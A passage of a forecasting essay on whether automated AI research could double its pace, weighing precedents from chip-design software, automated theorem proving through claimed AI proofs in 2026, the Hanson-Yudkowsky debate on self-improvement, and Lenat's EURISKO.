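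Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wage of skilled workers. The increase in effort ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. The spending covers research on manufacturing as well as design, so the result tests the whole industry's loop and not EDA alone.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and there is no obvious reason why the next doubling should take the same effort as the first. This is a fair criticism of the economists' baseline, but a forecaster can set the baseline aside because, whatever the reason, the loop needed many times more people to go at the same speed.

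The 18-fold rise also understates how much harder the problems became, because researchers in 2014 had far better computers and software than those in 1971. If these tools made each 2014 researcher five times as productive, a doubling took 90 times as much work as in 1971, measured at 1971 productivity. The growing difficulty more than offset the gains from better tools.

Experiments on the tools themselves gave similar results. Kahng and colleagues ran three small designs through versions of a leading placement and routing program released between 2010 and 2015. In an established manufacturing process, the 2010 version produced layouts that needed 13 percent more wire and 9 percent more power than the 2015 version's. Power therefore improved by less than 2 percent a year, near the bottom of the range for compilers. But when the researchers tried one of the designs in a newer process, the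 2010 and 2012 versions left thousands of violations of the factory's rules and couldn't complete the layout. Much of an update's value was that it worked on the next generation of chips at all. Even with updated tools, leading processors from 2007 on became only about 1.6 times as dense with each new process, though the process allowed twice the density.

A loop like this can run without accelerating. Suppose each generation of chips has twice as many gates and makes computers twice as fast. If a design program's running time is proportional to the number of gates, the next chip takes as long to process as the last one. If running time grows with the number of gates to the power of 1.5, each generation takes 1.4 times as long as the last unless programmers find better algorithms. Faster design software also does little to speed up the construction of a new factory.

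As the forecast question is worded, EDA did not double the pace of progress, because transistor density was already doubling every two years when engineers drew chips by hand. The answer would be very different if the baseline were what would have happened without the tools. Nobody can draw a hundred billion transistors by hand, so progress would have slowed to a fraction of its actual rate. The same ambiguity could affect forecasts of AI research if its problems become harder as fast as the agents improve.

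### Layout in 24 hours

In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA set out, through its IDEA programme, to develop software that could produce a factory-ready chip layout within one day, without human help. *The OpenROAD Project* explains that the software was eventually supposed to do this without making chips slower or larger or increasing their power use. OpenROAD, a group led by the University of California San Diego, took on much of this work. Its launch slides, OpenROAD (2018), compare the one-day target with the more than ten weeks that layout had taken for some image-processing chips at the University of Michigan.

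DARPA's $17.2 million in funding for OpenROAD ended in December 2023. By then the free software could produce a manufacturable layout within 24 hours, and users had made chips with it in processes from 180 down to 12 nanometres, according to UC San Diego's *Open-source Semiconductor Chip Design Tool Celebrates Success*. One prototyping company credited it with 500 designs sent for manufacture. The project met its target for speed. The quality of its layouts is less certain, since the university's account doesn't compare them with those of expert teams, and leading phone chips in 2023 used more advanced 3-nanometre processes. Commercial design software can cost $1 million a year per copy, so OpenROAD mainly helped students, researchers and start-ups who could not have designed a chip before.

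Layout is also only one part of a project. If it takes ten weeks of a year-long project, cutting it to a day makes the whole project about 1.2 times as fast.

Google's AlphaChip automates a still smaller step, the placement of a chip's large blocks, such as memories. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that their reinforcement learning system placed these blocks in under six hours and matched or beat human experts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and found that older techniques and a commercial tool often did better. Google replied that the reproduction had skipped pre-training and used far too little compute, and that its own engineers had used AlphaChip for several generations of AI chips. That use shows the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than what the best existing tools would have produced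 with the same time and compute, which is what the critics dispute. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even by Google's account AlphaChip searches for good positions within a problem that people have set, much as AutoML does.

### What language-model agents do in chip design

Agents are now taking on work that the older tools left to engineers. The three big EDA vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all offer them. But Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the vendors mean different things by "autonomous" and that the agents "all answer to older tools". Cadence has announced what it calls a fully autonomous design engineer. According to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026), engineers at Nvidia will each use Cadence's agents to run hundreds of simulations. Nvidia already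 uses billions of hours of computing time a year on such simulations, so cheaper engineering labour may increase the demand for compute.

In the most complete demonstration, an agent from the start-up Verkor turned a 219-word list of requirements into a verified, layout-ready processor in 12 hours, as Tom's Hardware reports in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. Commercial chips usually take 18 to 36 months, but they are far more complicated than this processor, which has a simple five-stage design of the kind taught to students. The agent also used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, however, Hsu took similar small processors from description to finished layout without a large budget, using one workstation, a consumer AI subscription and free design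 tools.

AI agents have also started to improve the design software. The system in *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) documents OpenROAD's code, combines this documentation with ideas from research papers, and plans changes. It then edits the code, runs the modified program on test designs, and keeps changes that improve measures chosen by people, such as wire length and speed. This is a more direct version of the industry's old loop, because AI is working on the software that lays out chips.

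In the 2026 survey, 82.8 percent of participants used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026). Participants used it mostly to find the causes of bugs, write tests, and identify which parts of a design the tests had missed.

In his March 2026 essay *AI tools*, Moshe Zalcberg explains why chip design lags behind software. Fewer than 7,000 of GitHub's 518 million projects are tagged with the main chip-description languages, so models have had little to learn from. A chip simulation can run overnight, while a software test often takes seconds. A mistake in a manufactured chip costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay. The major design tools are also proprietary, so models have had little training data on how they behave. None of these obstacles permanently limits what agents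 can do, but tests will still be slow and mistakes expensive even if models become much better at writing chip descriptions.

### Godbolt's comparison

Godbolt uses the history of chip design to argue that AI won't put programmers out of work. Automatic layout let chip designers go from the 6502's 3,500 transistors to the 134 billion in Apple's M2 Ultra, a 38-million-fold increase, without eliminating their jobs. He expects AI coding tools to do the same for software, with people defining problems and making the large design decisions while machines handle more of the implementation.

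The employment record supports him. Half a century of automation replaced many tasks but not the profession, and the most new people were needed in verification, which the tools made easier but did not take over. The 38-million-fold increase is weaker support, because much of a modern chip consists of memory and copies of the same circuit. Chip designers also had the unusual advantage of always having a larger chip to design, because factories could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Programmers and AI researchers will keep their jobs for the same reason only if demand for their work grows as fast as agents' output.

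The biggest difficulty, which Godbolt raises himself, is that chip design tools dealt with scale, while AI also contributes some of the creativity. He once asked Claude to add an impressive feature to a program he was about to present, and suggested tests. Claude instead proposed 3D graphics and a display of the computer's memory, which suited a live demonstration much better.

That was in April 2025, and agents have since taken on more of the designer's work. Synthesis and layout tools all start from a description that engineers have written, so they could never automate writing it. Verkor's agent also wrote the description, for a small processor. It could do so because the instructions such a chip must carry out have a published definition, and a program can check the design against it. Most of a new commercial chip has no such definition until engineers write one, and they often discover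 what they left out only when the first manufactured chips fail.

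## What automated theorem proving delivered before and after language models

In the first 65 years of automated theorem proving, computers found very few proofs that mathematicians cared about, even though the field looks easy to automate. Mathematicians don't have to write a new specification for each proof, as chip engineers do for each chip, because they have had a complete standard of correctness for about a century: a formal proof is valid if each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a computer can check that. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved dozens of famous problems.

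### The Logic Theorist and the ten-year forecast

In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, the first well-known program for finding proofs. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that would imply it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the three researchers listed the program as a co-author of a short article about these results, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not publish it.

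In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist (2020) reprints their list of predictions, which also included that a computer would become world chess champion. Simon and Newell based the list on what programs could already do and how fast research was moving. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about thirty years late.

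The theorem took much longer. Decades after the forecast, Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Computers had proved some well-known results and suggested some important conjectures. Doron Zeilberger, for example, wrote a program to prove a theorem of John Conway's whose original proofs had been lost. Colton found that computers mostly helped people make their own discoveries. In one example, he had a program sort the numbers from 1 to 100 by a certain property, noticed a pattern in the output, and worked out a theorem himself.

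### How a classical prover searches

Most later provers worked forwards, from known facts. The standard method, resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965, assumes the opposite of what it has to prove and combines facts until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the program has to prove that 12 is even, given that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4. It adds the assumption that 12 is not even. This assumption and the first fact imply that 12 is not a multiple of 4, which contradicts the second fact, so 12 must be even.

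The difficulty is choosing which facts to combine, because the number of pairs grows quickly and nearly all of the new facts are true but useless. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields something new, the program has 595 facts after the first round and about 17,800 after the second. In the third round there are about 158 million pairs.

Working backwards doesn't avoid the problem. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, and 20 steps is short for a proof.

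Programmers slowed this growth with rules of thumb, such as trying short formulas first and discarding any fact that is a special case of another. These rules helped a lot, but most were based on a formula's shape. Mathematicians choose steps partly by remembering what worked on similar problems, and for decades provers could do very little of this.

### The record up to 2022

Classical provers had their most famous success in October 1996, when EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had asked in 1933 whether they were, and several good mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, had failed to settle the question. EQP found the proof after searching for about eight days on a single processor.

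The Robbins problem suited the method unusually well because it can be stated in three equations and requires no other mathematics. Steve Winker had also made it easier by showing that it would be enough to derive one of a few simpler equations, and EQP derived one. Even this success did not quite match the forecast that a computer would discover the theorem as well as prove it, because Robbins had posed the question himself.

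Other researchers worked on proof assistants, in which a person writes a proof in a formal language and the computer checks every step. Writing proofs this way is slow. Thomas Hales and a large team spent more than a decade formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, and finished in 2014.

Automated tools called hammers took over some of this work. When a user reaches a small step, the hammer picks out facts from the library that look relevant, passes them to classical provers, and translates any proof they find into a form the assistant accepts. In 2014 Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban reported that their system could prove 39 percent of the 14,185 theorems in Hales's project, given 30 seconds for each. By 2023 Urban and other colleagues had reached about 60 percent on Mizar, another large library.

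These rates are less impressive than they sound, because people had already broken the mathematics into thousands of small pieces. If the 39 percent had taken 39 percent of the team's time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6. The gain was probably smaller, since hammers solve the easy steps. Only people who wrote formal proofs benefited, and very few mathematicians wrote them.

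Classical provers became a routine way to check chip designs in industry, but they did not noticeably change the pace of mathematics, and they replaced no mathematicians. A forecaster filling in the form for this precedent in 2022 would have recorded an even weaker result than for AutoML.

### From olympiad problems to open problems

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students. People translated the six problems into the language of Lean, a proof assistant. AlphaProof's neural network proposed proof steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, though it needed up to three days for some. A companion program solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

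A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 points. They worked within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, so nobody had to translate anything. Other companies soon caught up, and the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold level on the latest olympiad.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a skilled teenager can find in a few hours, but the models soon went on to solve research problems. For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI models, some with more human help than others, solved over half of them within a week. On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted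 a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

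On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost every one from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the results solved the problem completely and another 27 percent solved special cases. It also reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent.

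Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures is about eleven times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still less than a mathematician's salary for a month or two.

### Two theorems from November 2026

Totals like these don't measure how hard the problems were, so it helps to look at particular results. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in the late 1970s. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but there is a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table, and nobody had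 found one for the permanent.

The two proofs establish that no quick way exists. "Quick" here means that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations

for some constant c. This equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3), and because that power keeps growing with n, the total eventually exceeds any fixed power. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method for the permanent needs about 2ⁿ operations, so there is still a big gap. Researchers had long regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

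The next day OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks spend most of their time multiplying. If the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n^ω, the schoolbook method has ω = 3, so doubling n makes the work 8 times as large. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that makes it only 7 times as large. Later researchers reduced this factor to a little over 5, an exponent of about 2.37. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, a factor of about 4.8.

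OpenAI had published the method that reaches exponent 9/4 in October, and the computer scientist Shpilka (2026) reworked it within three weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November, OpenAI added the proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the proof's length as 111 pages. The proof surprised experts more than the method had. Many had been confident that the exponent was 2, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

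The lower bound also separates this work from the automated searches described earlier. A search like AlphaEvolve's can find a faster method by trying candidates and timing them. But a lower bound applies to every possible method, so testing candidates cannot prove it.

The 9/4 theorem may be the cleanest fulfilment of Simon and Newell's forecast. Valiant had conjectured VP ≠ VNP, so the AI systems only had to prove it, but on matrix multiplication most experts had the wrong answer. An AI system discovered the right one and proved it, 68 years after a forecast that had allowed ten. (The theorem won't necessarily make AI training cheaper. Earlier record-setting methods were of no practical use, because they beat simpler ones only on impossibly large matrices.)

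### How much faster mathematics became

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, provides the best measure of the overall change. The author, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. In the six months to early December 2026, the number was 32. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

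AI was involved in nearly all the recent solutions. Binder's figures for the top 300 problems, quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), show that 95 were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these, and people working without AI resolved the other seven.

Binder found no evidence that AI succeeds only by refuting false conjectures, which takes just one counterexample. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results in the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, among OpenAI's 372 results.

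Measured by famous problems solved, mathematics easily passes the version of the doubling test that applies to the forecast question. Even if nobody solved another of the top 100 problems in the next six months, the year's total would be eight times the old record. Faster computers alone can't explain this, because classical provers were already running on fast computers in 2022.

It is much less clear whether mathematics as a whole now progresses eight times as fast. Famous open problems accumulated over decades, and a sudden ability to solve some of them produces a burst of solutions that may not last. Mathematicians also do a lot besides solving famous problems. djbinder describes the aim of mathematics as a better understanding of formal structures, and this understanding may lag well behind the proofs. Aaronson thinks it could take years to understand the new solutions.

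Mathematicians are still needed. People posed nearly all of these problems, and models need very different amounts of help to solve them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis on November 20 after months of expert-guided work with Claude. At the other extreme, three computer scientists used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find the fastest possible kind of algorithm for a classic problem about connecting points with links of minimum total weight. They checked and simplified the work, but said that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

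### What changed

Most obviously, general models replaced specialised provers. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, so it can suggest the few steps an expert might consider instead of listing every legal one. If this narrows ten options per step to two, the search for a 20-step proof covers about a million sequences instead of 10²⁰. A language model can also take much larger steps than a classical prover, such as proposing an intermediate result or borrowing a technique from another field.

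Companies also began to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AlphaProof attempted millions of formal problems, and whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the choices that produced it more likely. Zoph and Le had trained their controller in much the same way in 2016, but it learned to design neural networks for a single task. A model trained on proofs can apply what it learns from one to the next problem, and some of that learning carries over to other subjects.

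The third change was increased funding. McCune had one processor for eight days. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on general models because they can also sell the models for programming and office work. Mathematics benefits from that investment, which is larger than any government would have made in theorem proving.

AI research shares some of these advantages more fully than others, so it would be useful to know which change mattered most. Outsiders can't tell, because the changes arrived together and the companies have published too little about their strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a proof of VP ≠ VNP ready on the same day, and Aaronson thinks the techniques look similar. That suggests the cause is something the companies have in common, but this is consistent with all three explanations.

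### What stayed the same

Mathematicians still have a fast and exact way to check proofs. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no human referee could have read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified the proof in about a day.

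1. They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

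The first of these checks requires an understanding of number theory, but it covers a short statement rather than 17 million lines, and the other checks are mechanical.

Models can also produce good mathematics without a formal check of each result. Only 42 percent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. But those models had presumably learned to reason partly from problems with checkable answers, so the evaluator may still have contributed to the results.

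Researchers have had computer proof checkers since the late 1960s, but for half a century these helped to confirm proofs much more than to find them, so an exact evaluator wasn't enough by itself. Colton pointed out that anyone can define a new concept in number theory, but it counts as a discovery only if it leads to interesting results. Lean can't test for that, and AI systems have gotten around the problem by working mostly on the many questions that mathematicians already knew to be important.

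### A poor guide to the next method

By 2022, computers had gone 65 years without discovering and proving an important theorem. AI did so within the next four years. A forecaster who applied the small-sample formula (k + ½) / (n + 1) to the record in 2022 would have estimated the chance of success at 0.5 / 66, or about 0.8 percent a year, and therefore about 3 percent over those four years.

Three percent may have been a good estimate for classical provers, but it would have been a mistake to apply it to everything that might replace them. In each of those 65 years, roughly the same kind of method failed for roughly the same reason, so those years provided far less information about a different method than 65 independent observations would have.

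One objection is that this is hindsight. People have announced many new methods, and most disappointed. Resolution caused a lot of excitement in the 1960s, then ran into the same explosive growth in the search space as its predecessors. A forecaster who ignored the record every time somebody proposed a new method would have been wrong for decades.

The forecaster needed to ask whether the new method removed the cause of the old failures. Resolution didn't, because it still had no good way to tell promising steps from useless ones. Language models provided one, and there were early signs of this in 2020, when OpenAI used a language model to propose steps in formal proofs. Those signs would have been a good reason to go well above 3 percent, though not to predict a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026.

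Agents largely escape AutoML's narrow search spaces, but they still have to rely on small experiments when large ones would take too much compute. AutoML's record should therefore count for more than the classical provers' record did, but for much less than it would in a forecast about another architecture search.

### Counting the evidence once

The systems that proved these theorems are general language models, often working as agents, and closely related models would do the automated AI research. Their mathematics is evidence about the same technology being forecast, whereas a precedent should show what happened when people automated technical work by other means. So these results don't make theorem proving the strongest precedent for fast automation.

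Using the same results in both ways can badly distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will double the pace of AI research by some date. Suppose also that the 2026 mathematical results are three times as likely if the doubling will happen as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If the forecaster had already tripled the starting odds because "theorem proving was transformed", the same calculation gives 9 to 4, or 69 percent, which is 26 points higher because the same theorems are counted twice.

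The simplest solution is to include theorem proving in the reference class only up to 2022, as a field in which automation delivered very little. The results since 2024 belong with the direct evidence about language models, alongside the coding agents and Verkor's chip-design agent. AlphaProof is a borderline case because it was built for mathematics alone, but its placement makes little difference because it solved only olympiad problems.

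The forecaster removes the final success from the precedent, leaving 65 years of disappointment, but still counts that success in full as direct evidence. The forecaster then has to weigh it alongside less spectacular results from similar models, such as METR's finding in August that records for improving algorithms were not yet falling noticeably faster.

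## Which features make a precedent apt for language-model agents

Language models removed the main cause of the old theorem provers' failures, so the provers' record was a poor guide to what came next. A forecaster can judge the other precedents by asking what helped or hindered each tool, and whether the same causes affect agents that do AI research. AutoML, for example, is a poor match if its results depended on conditions that agents don't share, even though both involve automating AI research.

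### Seven features and why they matter

Each of these features could plausibly have changed how much a tool achieved.

- Breadth of tasks covered. A tool saves time only on the work it can do, and Amdahl's law turns that share of the work into a ceiling on the overall speed-up.
- Who sets the search space. If people list the options, the tool can't find anything they left out, and progress stops until somebody writes a better list.
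- Who supplies the evaluator, and what a test costs. Automated methods learn by trial and error, so expensive tests mean fewer trials, and misleading tests mean that the tool improves the wrong thing.
- Whether the tool improves the process that makes the tool. If it does, one gain can lead to another. If it doesn't, users get each gain once.
- Whether it gets better with general investment. A tool that only its own small field pays for improves slowly, while a tool that companies also sell for other purposes improves at their expense.
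- The share of work left to people. This sets the pace once the tool has done its part. It differs from breadth because a compiler does one task completely, while an agent may attempt all of a researcher's tasks and still need a person to check each result.
- How easily users adopt it. The forecast question has a deadline, and a tool that takes decades to spread will miss it however good it is.

In the table, a score of 2 means the feature favours a large and fast effect, 0 means it works against one, and 1 is in between. The scores for theorem provers cover the period up to 2022, and those for agents describe their use in AI research in late 2026.

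| Feature | AutoML | Compilers | Chip design software | Theorem provers | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | 0: settings and architectures only | 1: all translation into machine code, but no design | 1: layout and many checks | 0: small steps in proofs that people had planned | 2: coding, running experiments, analysis, writing |
| Freedom of search space | 0: people listed the options | 0: people wrote the permitted rewrites | 0: engineers' description fixed what the circuit does | 1: any valid proof, but of a statement that people chose | 2: any program or experiment that an agent can write |
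| Evaluator | 1: automatic score, but every test was a training run | 2: the language's definition settled what was correct | 1: automatic checks, but slow simulations | 2: exact and cheap | 1: cheap small runs, but costly large ones |
| Improves its own making | 0: results seldom improved the next search | 1: compilers compile compilers, with small gains | 1: runs on chips it helped design, but each round needs new manufacturing | 0: proofs didn't improve the prover | 2: agents write code and run experiments for their successors |
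| Gains from general investment | 1: faster chips helped, but few outsiders paid for better search | 1: faster computers helped, but each compiler needed specialists | 1: faster computers helped, but chip companies paid for the tools | 0: faster computers barely dented the explosive search | 2: sales of coding and office products pay for the same models |
| Little work left to people | 0: ideas, data, code and interpretation | 1: deciding what to build | 1: the description and much of verification | 0: nearly all important proofs | 1: choosing problems and judging results |
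| Ease of adoption | 1: simple as a tuning service, expensive as architecture search | 2: scientists learned FORTRAN in days | 1: expensive licences and new ways of working | 0: users had to write formal proofs | 2: users give instructions in ordinary language |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Compilers and chip design software come closest to agents. If we add up the gaps across features, both are 6 points away, compared with 9 for AutoML and 11 for theorem provers. AutoML matches the agents' score on only one feature, the evaluator.

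These totals are rough, because they weight every feature equally and another forecaster could score many of the features a point higher or lower. The ranking agrees with the historical record, in which compilers and chip design software raised productivity most, but this barely tests the scoring, because seven features can be scored to fit almost any four known outcomes. Agents' total of 12 is also well above the precedents' range of 3 to 8. The table can therefore help a forecaster decide what to learn from each precedent, but it can't predict the outcome for a tool that scores 12.

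A proper test needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a debate from long before language-model agents existed or a comparison of several fields that all had access to the same models in 2026.

### Past tools in the 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with tools that people use to make other tools. Sometimes a group of tools forms a short cycle in which each helps improve the next, so they all get better for a while. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds such a group, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries.

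Hanson thinks the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to this plan. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build better and better tools for thinking, and in 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool takes a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

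One of Hanson's comparisons, with the long history of growth, pointed towards fast change. Growth had sped up suddenly with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the world economy would start to double every week to every month. Hanson put the chance that this pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put that chance above 10 percent.

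Engelbart's team didn't work much faster with its own tools, which is relevant to whether the pace of AI research will double. His failure to take over the computer industry matters little to that question, because a doubling doesn't require a single winner.

Yudkowsky objected that a historical pattern lasts only as long as its causes do. Moore's law, for example, came from human engineers thinking at human speed, so a forecaster shouldn't extend it into a period when much faster machines do the engineering. When the causes are changing, Yudkowsky preferred to reason about the process and accept loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here". Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, but a chemist who knows how it acts on muscles could predict this even if nobody had ever drunk it.

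Hanson replied that what counts as similar depends on the purpose, so the choice isn't simply between surface resemblance and deep causes. A hammer and a mask may have the same texture and colours, which matters a lot to someone who wants to hang them on a wall but has no bearing on how hard they are to carry. Hanson took his own categories from research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them on other cases.

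Yudkowsky answered that one can't choose the relevant similarities without already having some idea of what causes what. He is right, so each of the seven features needs a reason. But Hanson's standard is also fair, because a causal story that nobody has tried on other cases may be only an intuition.

### Loops that stop

Yudkowsky used compilers to show that a tool can improve itself without starting an intelligence explosion. Suppose programmers write an optimising compiler in the language it translates, then use it to compile itself. The new version runs faster but turns every program into the same machine code as before, so compiling it again changes nothing.

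He allowed for one exception. A compiler with a time limit might find more optimisations if it ran faster. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and every later gain is a fifth as large as the one before. The gains are then 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points and so on, which add up to 25. In general,

total gain = first gain / (1 − k)

where k is the size of each gain relative to the previous one. In this example k is 0.2. Starting from the same 20 percent, k = 0.5 would give a total gain of 40 percent and k = 0.9 would give 200 percent. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

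The symbol k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In the first reactor, in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses k to distinguish three futures for AI that uses its abilities to improve itself. Below 1, the easy improvements run out and progress dies out. Slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, and well above 1 there is an intelligence explosion. He offers the reactor only as an illustration, since nobody can calculate k for AI as Enrico Fermi did for uranium.

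The same reasoning explains Engelbart's result. His software helped people write and edit, but they still had to think of the ideas. Yudkowsky pointed out that a tool that seems to make someone 20 percent more productive may make them only 2 percent better at inventing the next tool, and only that 2 percent gain compounds. Most progress in computing also happened outside Engelbart's laboratory, where his team's improvements could not speed it up.

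So a loop alone is a weak reason to expect acceleration. The size of k depends on other features, especially how much of the work the tool leaves to people. Agents get a 2 for improving the process that makes them because they take part in so many of its steps, but k could still be below 1.

### EURISKO

Unlike an optimising compiler, a program named EURISKO could change its own method. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1976, after his program AM had rediscovered a number of mathematical concepts by modifying small pieces of code and keeping the interesting results. AM eventually stopped making progress because its rules of thumb didn't suit the new subjects it had reached. Lenat designed EURISKO so that it could modify its own rules of thumb.

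EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO varied the designs, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, while most human players brought about twenty giant ones. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody on the project had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

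Lenat went through EURISKO's results every morning, removing rules he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. In *EURISKO*, he gives himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent. The program could rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, but those changes always caused bugs, and it stalled despite having almost complete freedom to improve itself.

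Lenat traced the problem to how he had written the rules. Short pieces of code in Lisp, the language he used, happen to correspond closely to mathematical ideas, so a small change to one of AM's definitions often produced another sensible concept. But the rules of thumb were long blocks of code, and almost any change ruined them. Results improved after Lenat and his program split the rules into smaller parts, averaging 3 lines instead of 60. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* acknowledges that learning new rules was much harder than expected. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) notes that AM had seemed to promise a generation of automated super-mathematicians, which never appeared.

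Yudkowsky thought EURISKO failed because it made its changes either blindly or by simple procedures. It lacked what he called insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. Language models have much of this knowledge about code, and the changes they propose usually make sense. EURISKO, like the old theorem provers, therefore failed for a reason that largely doesn't apply to language models, so its failure should not lower a forecast for agents very much.

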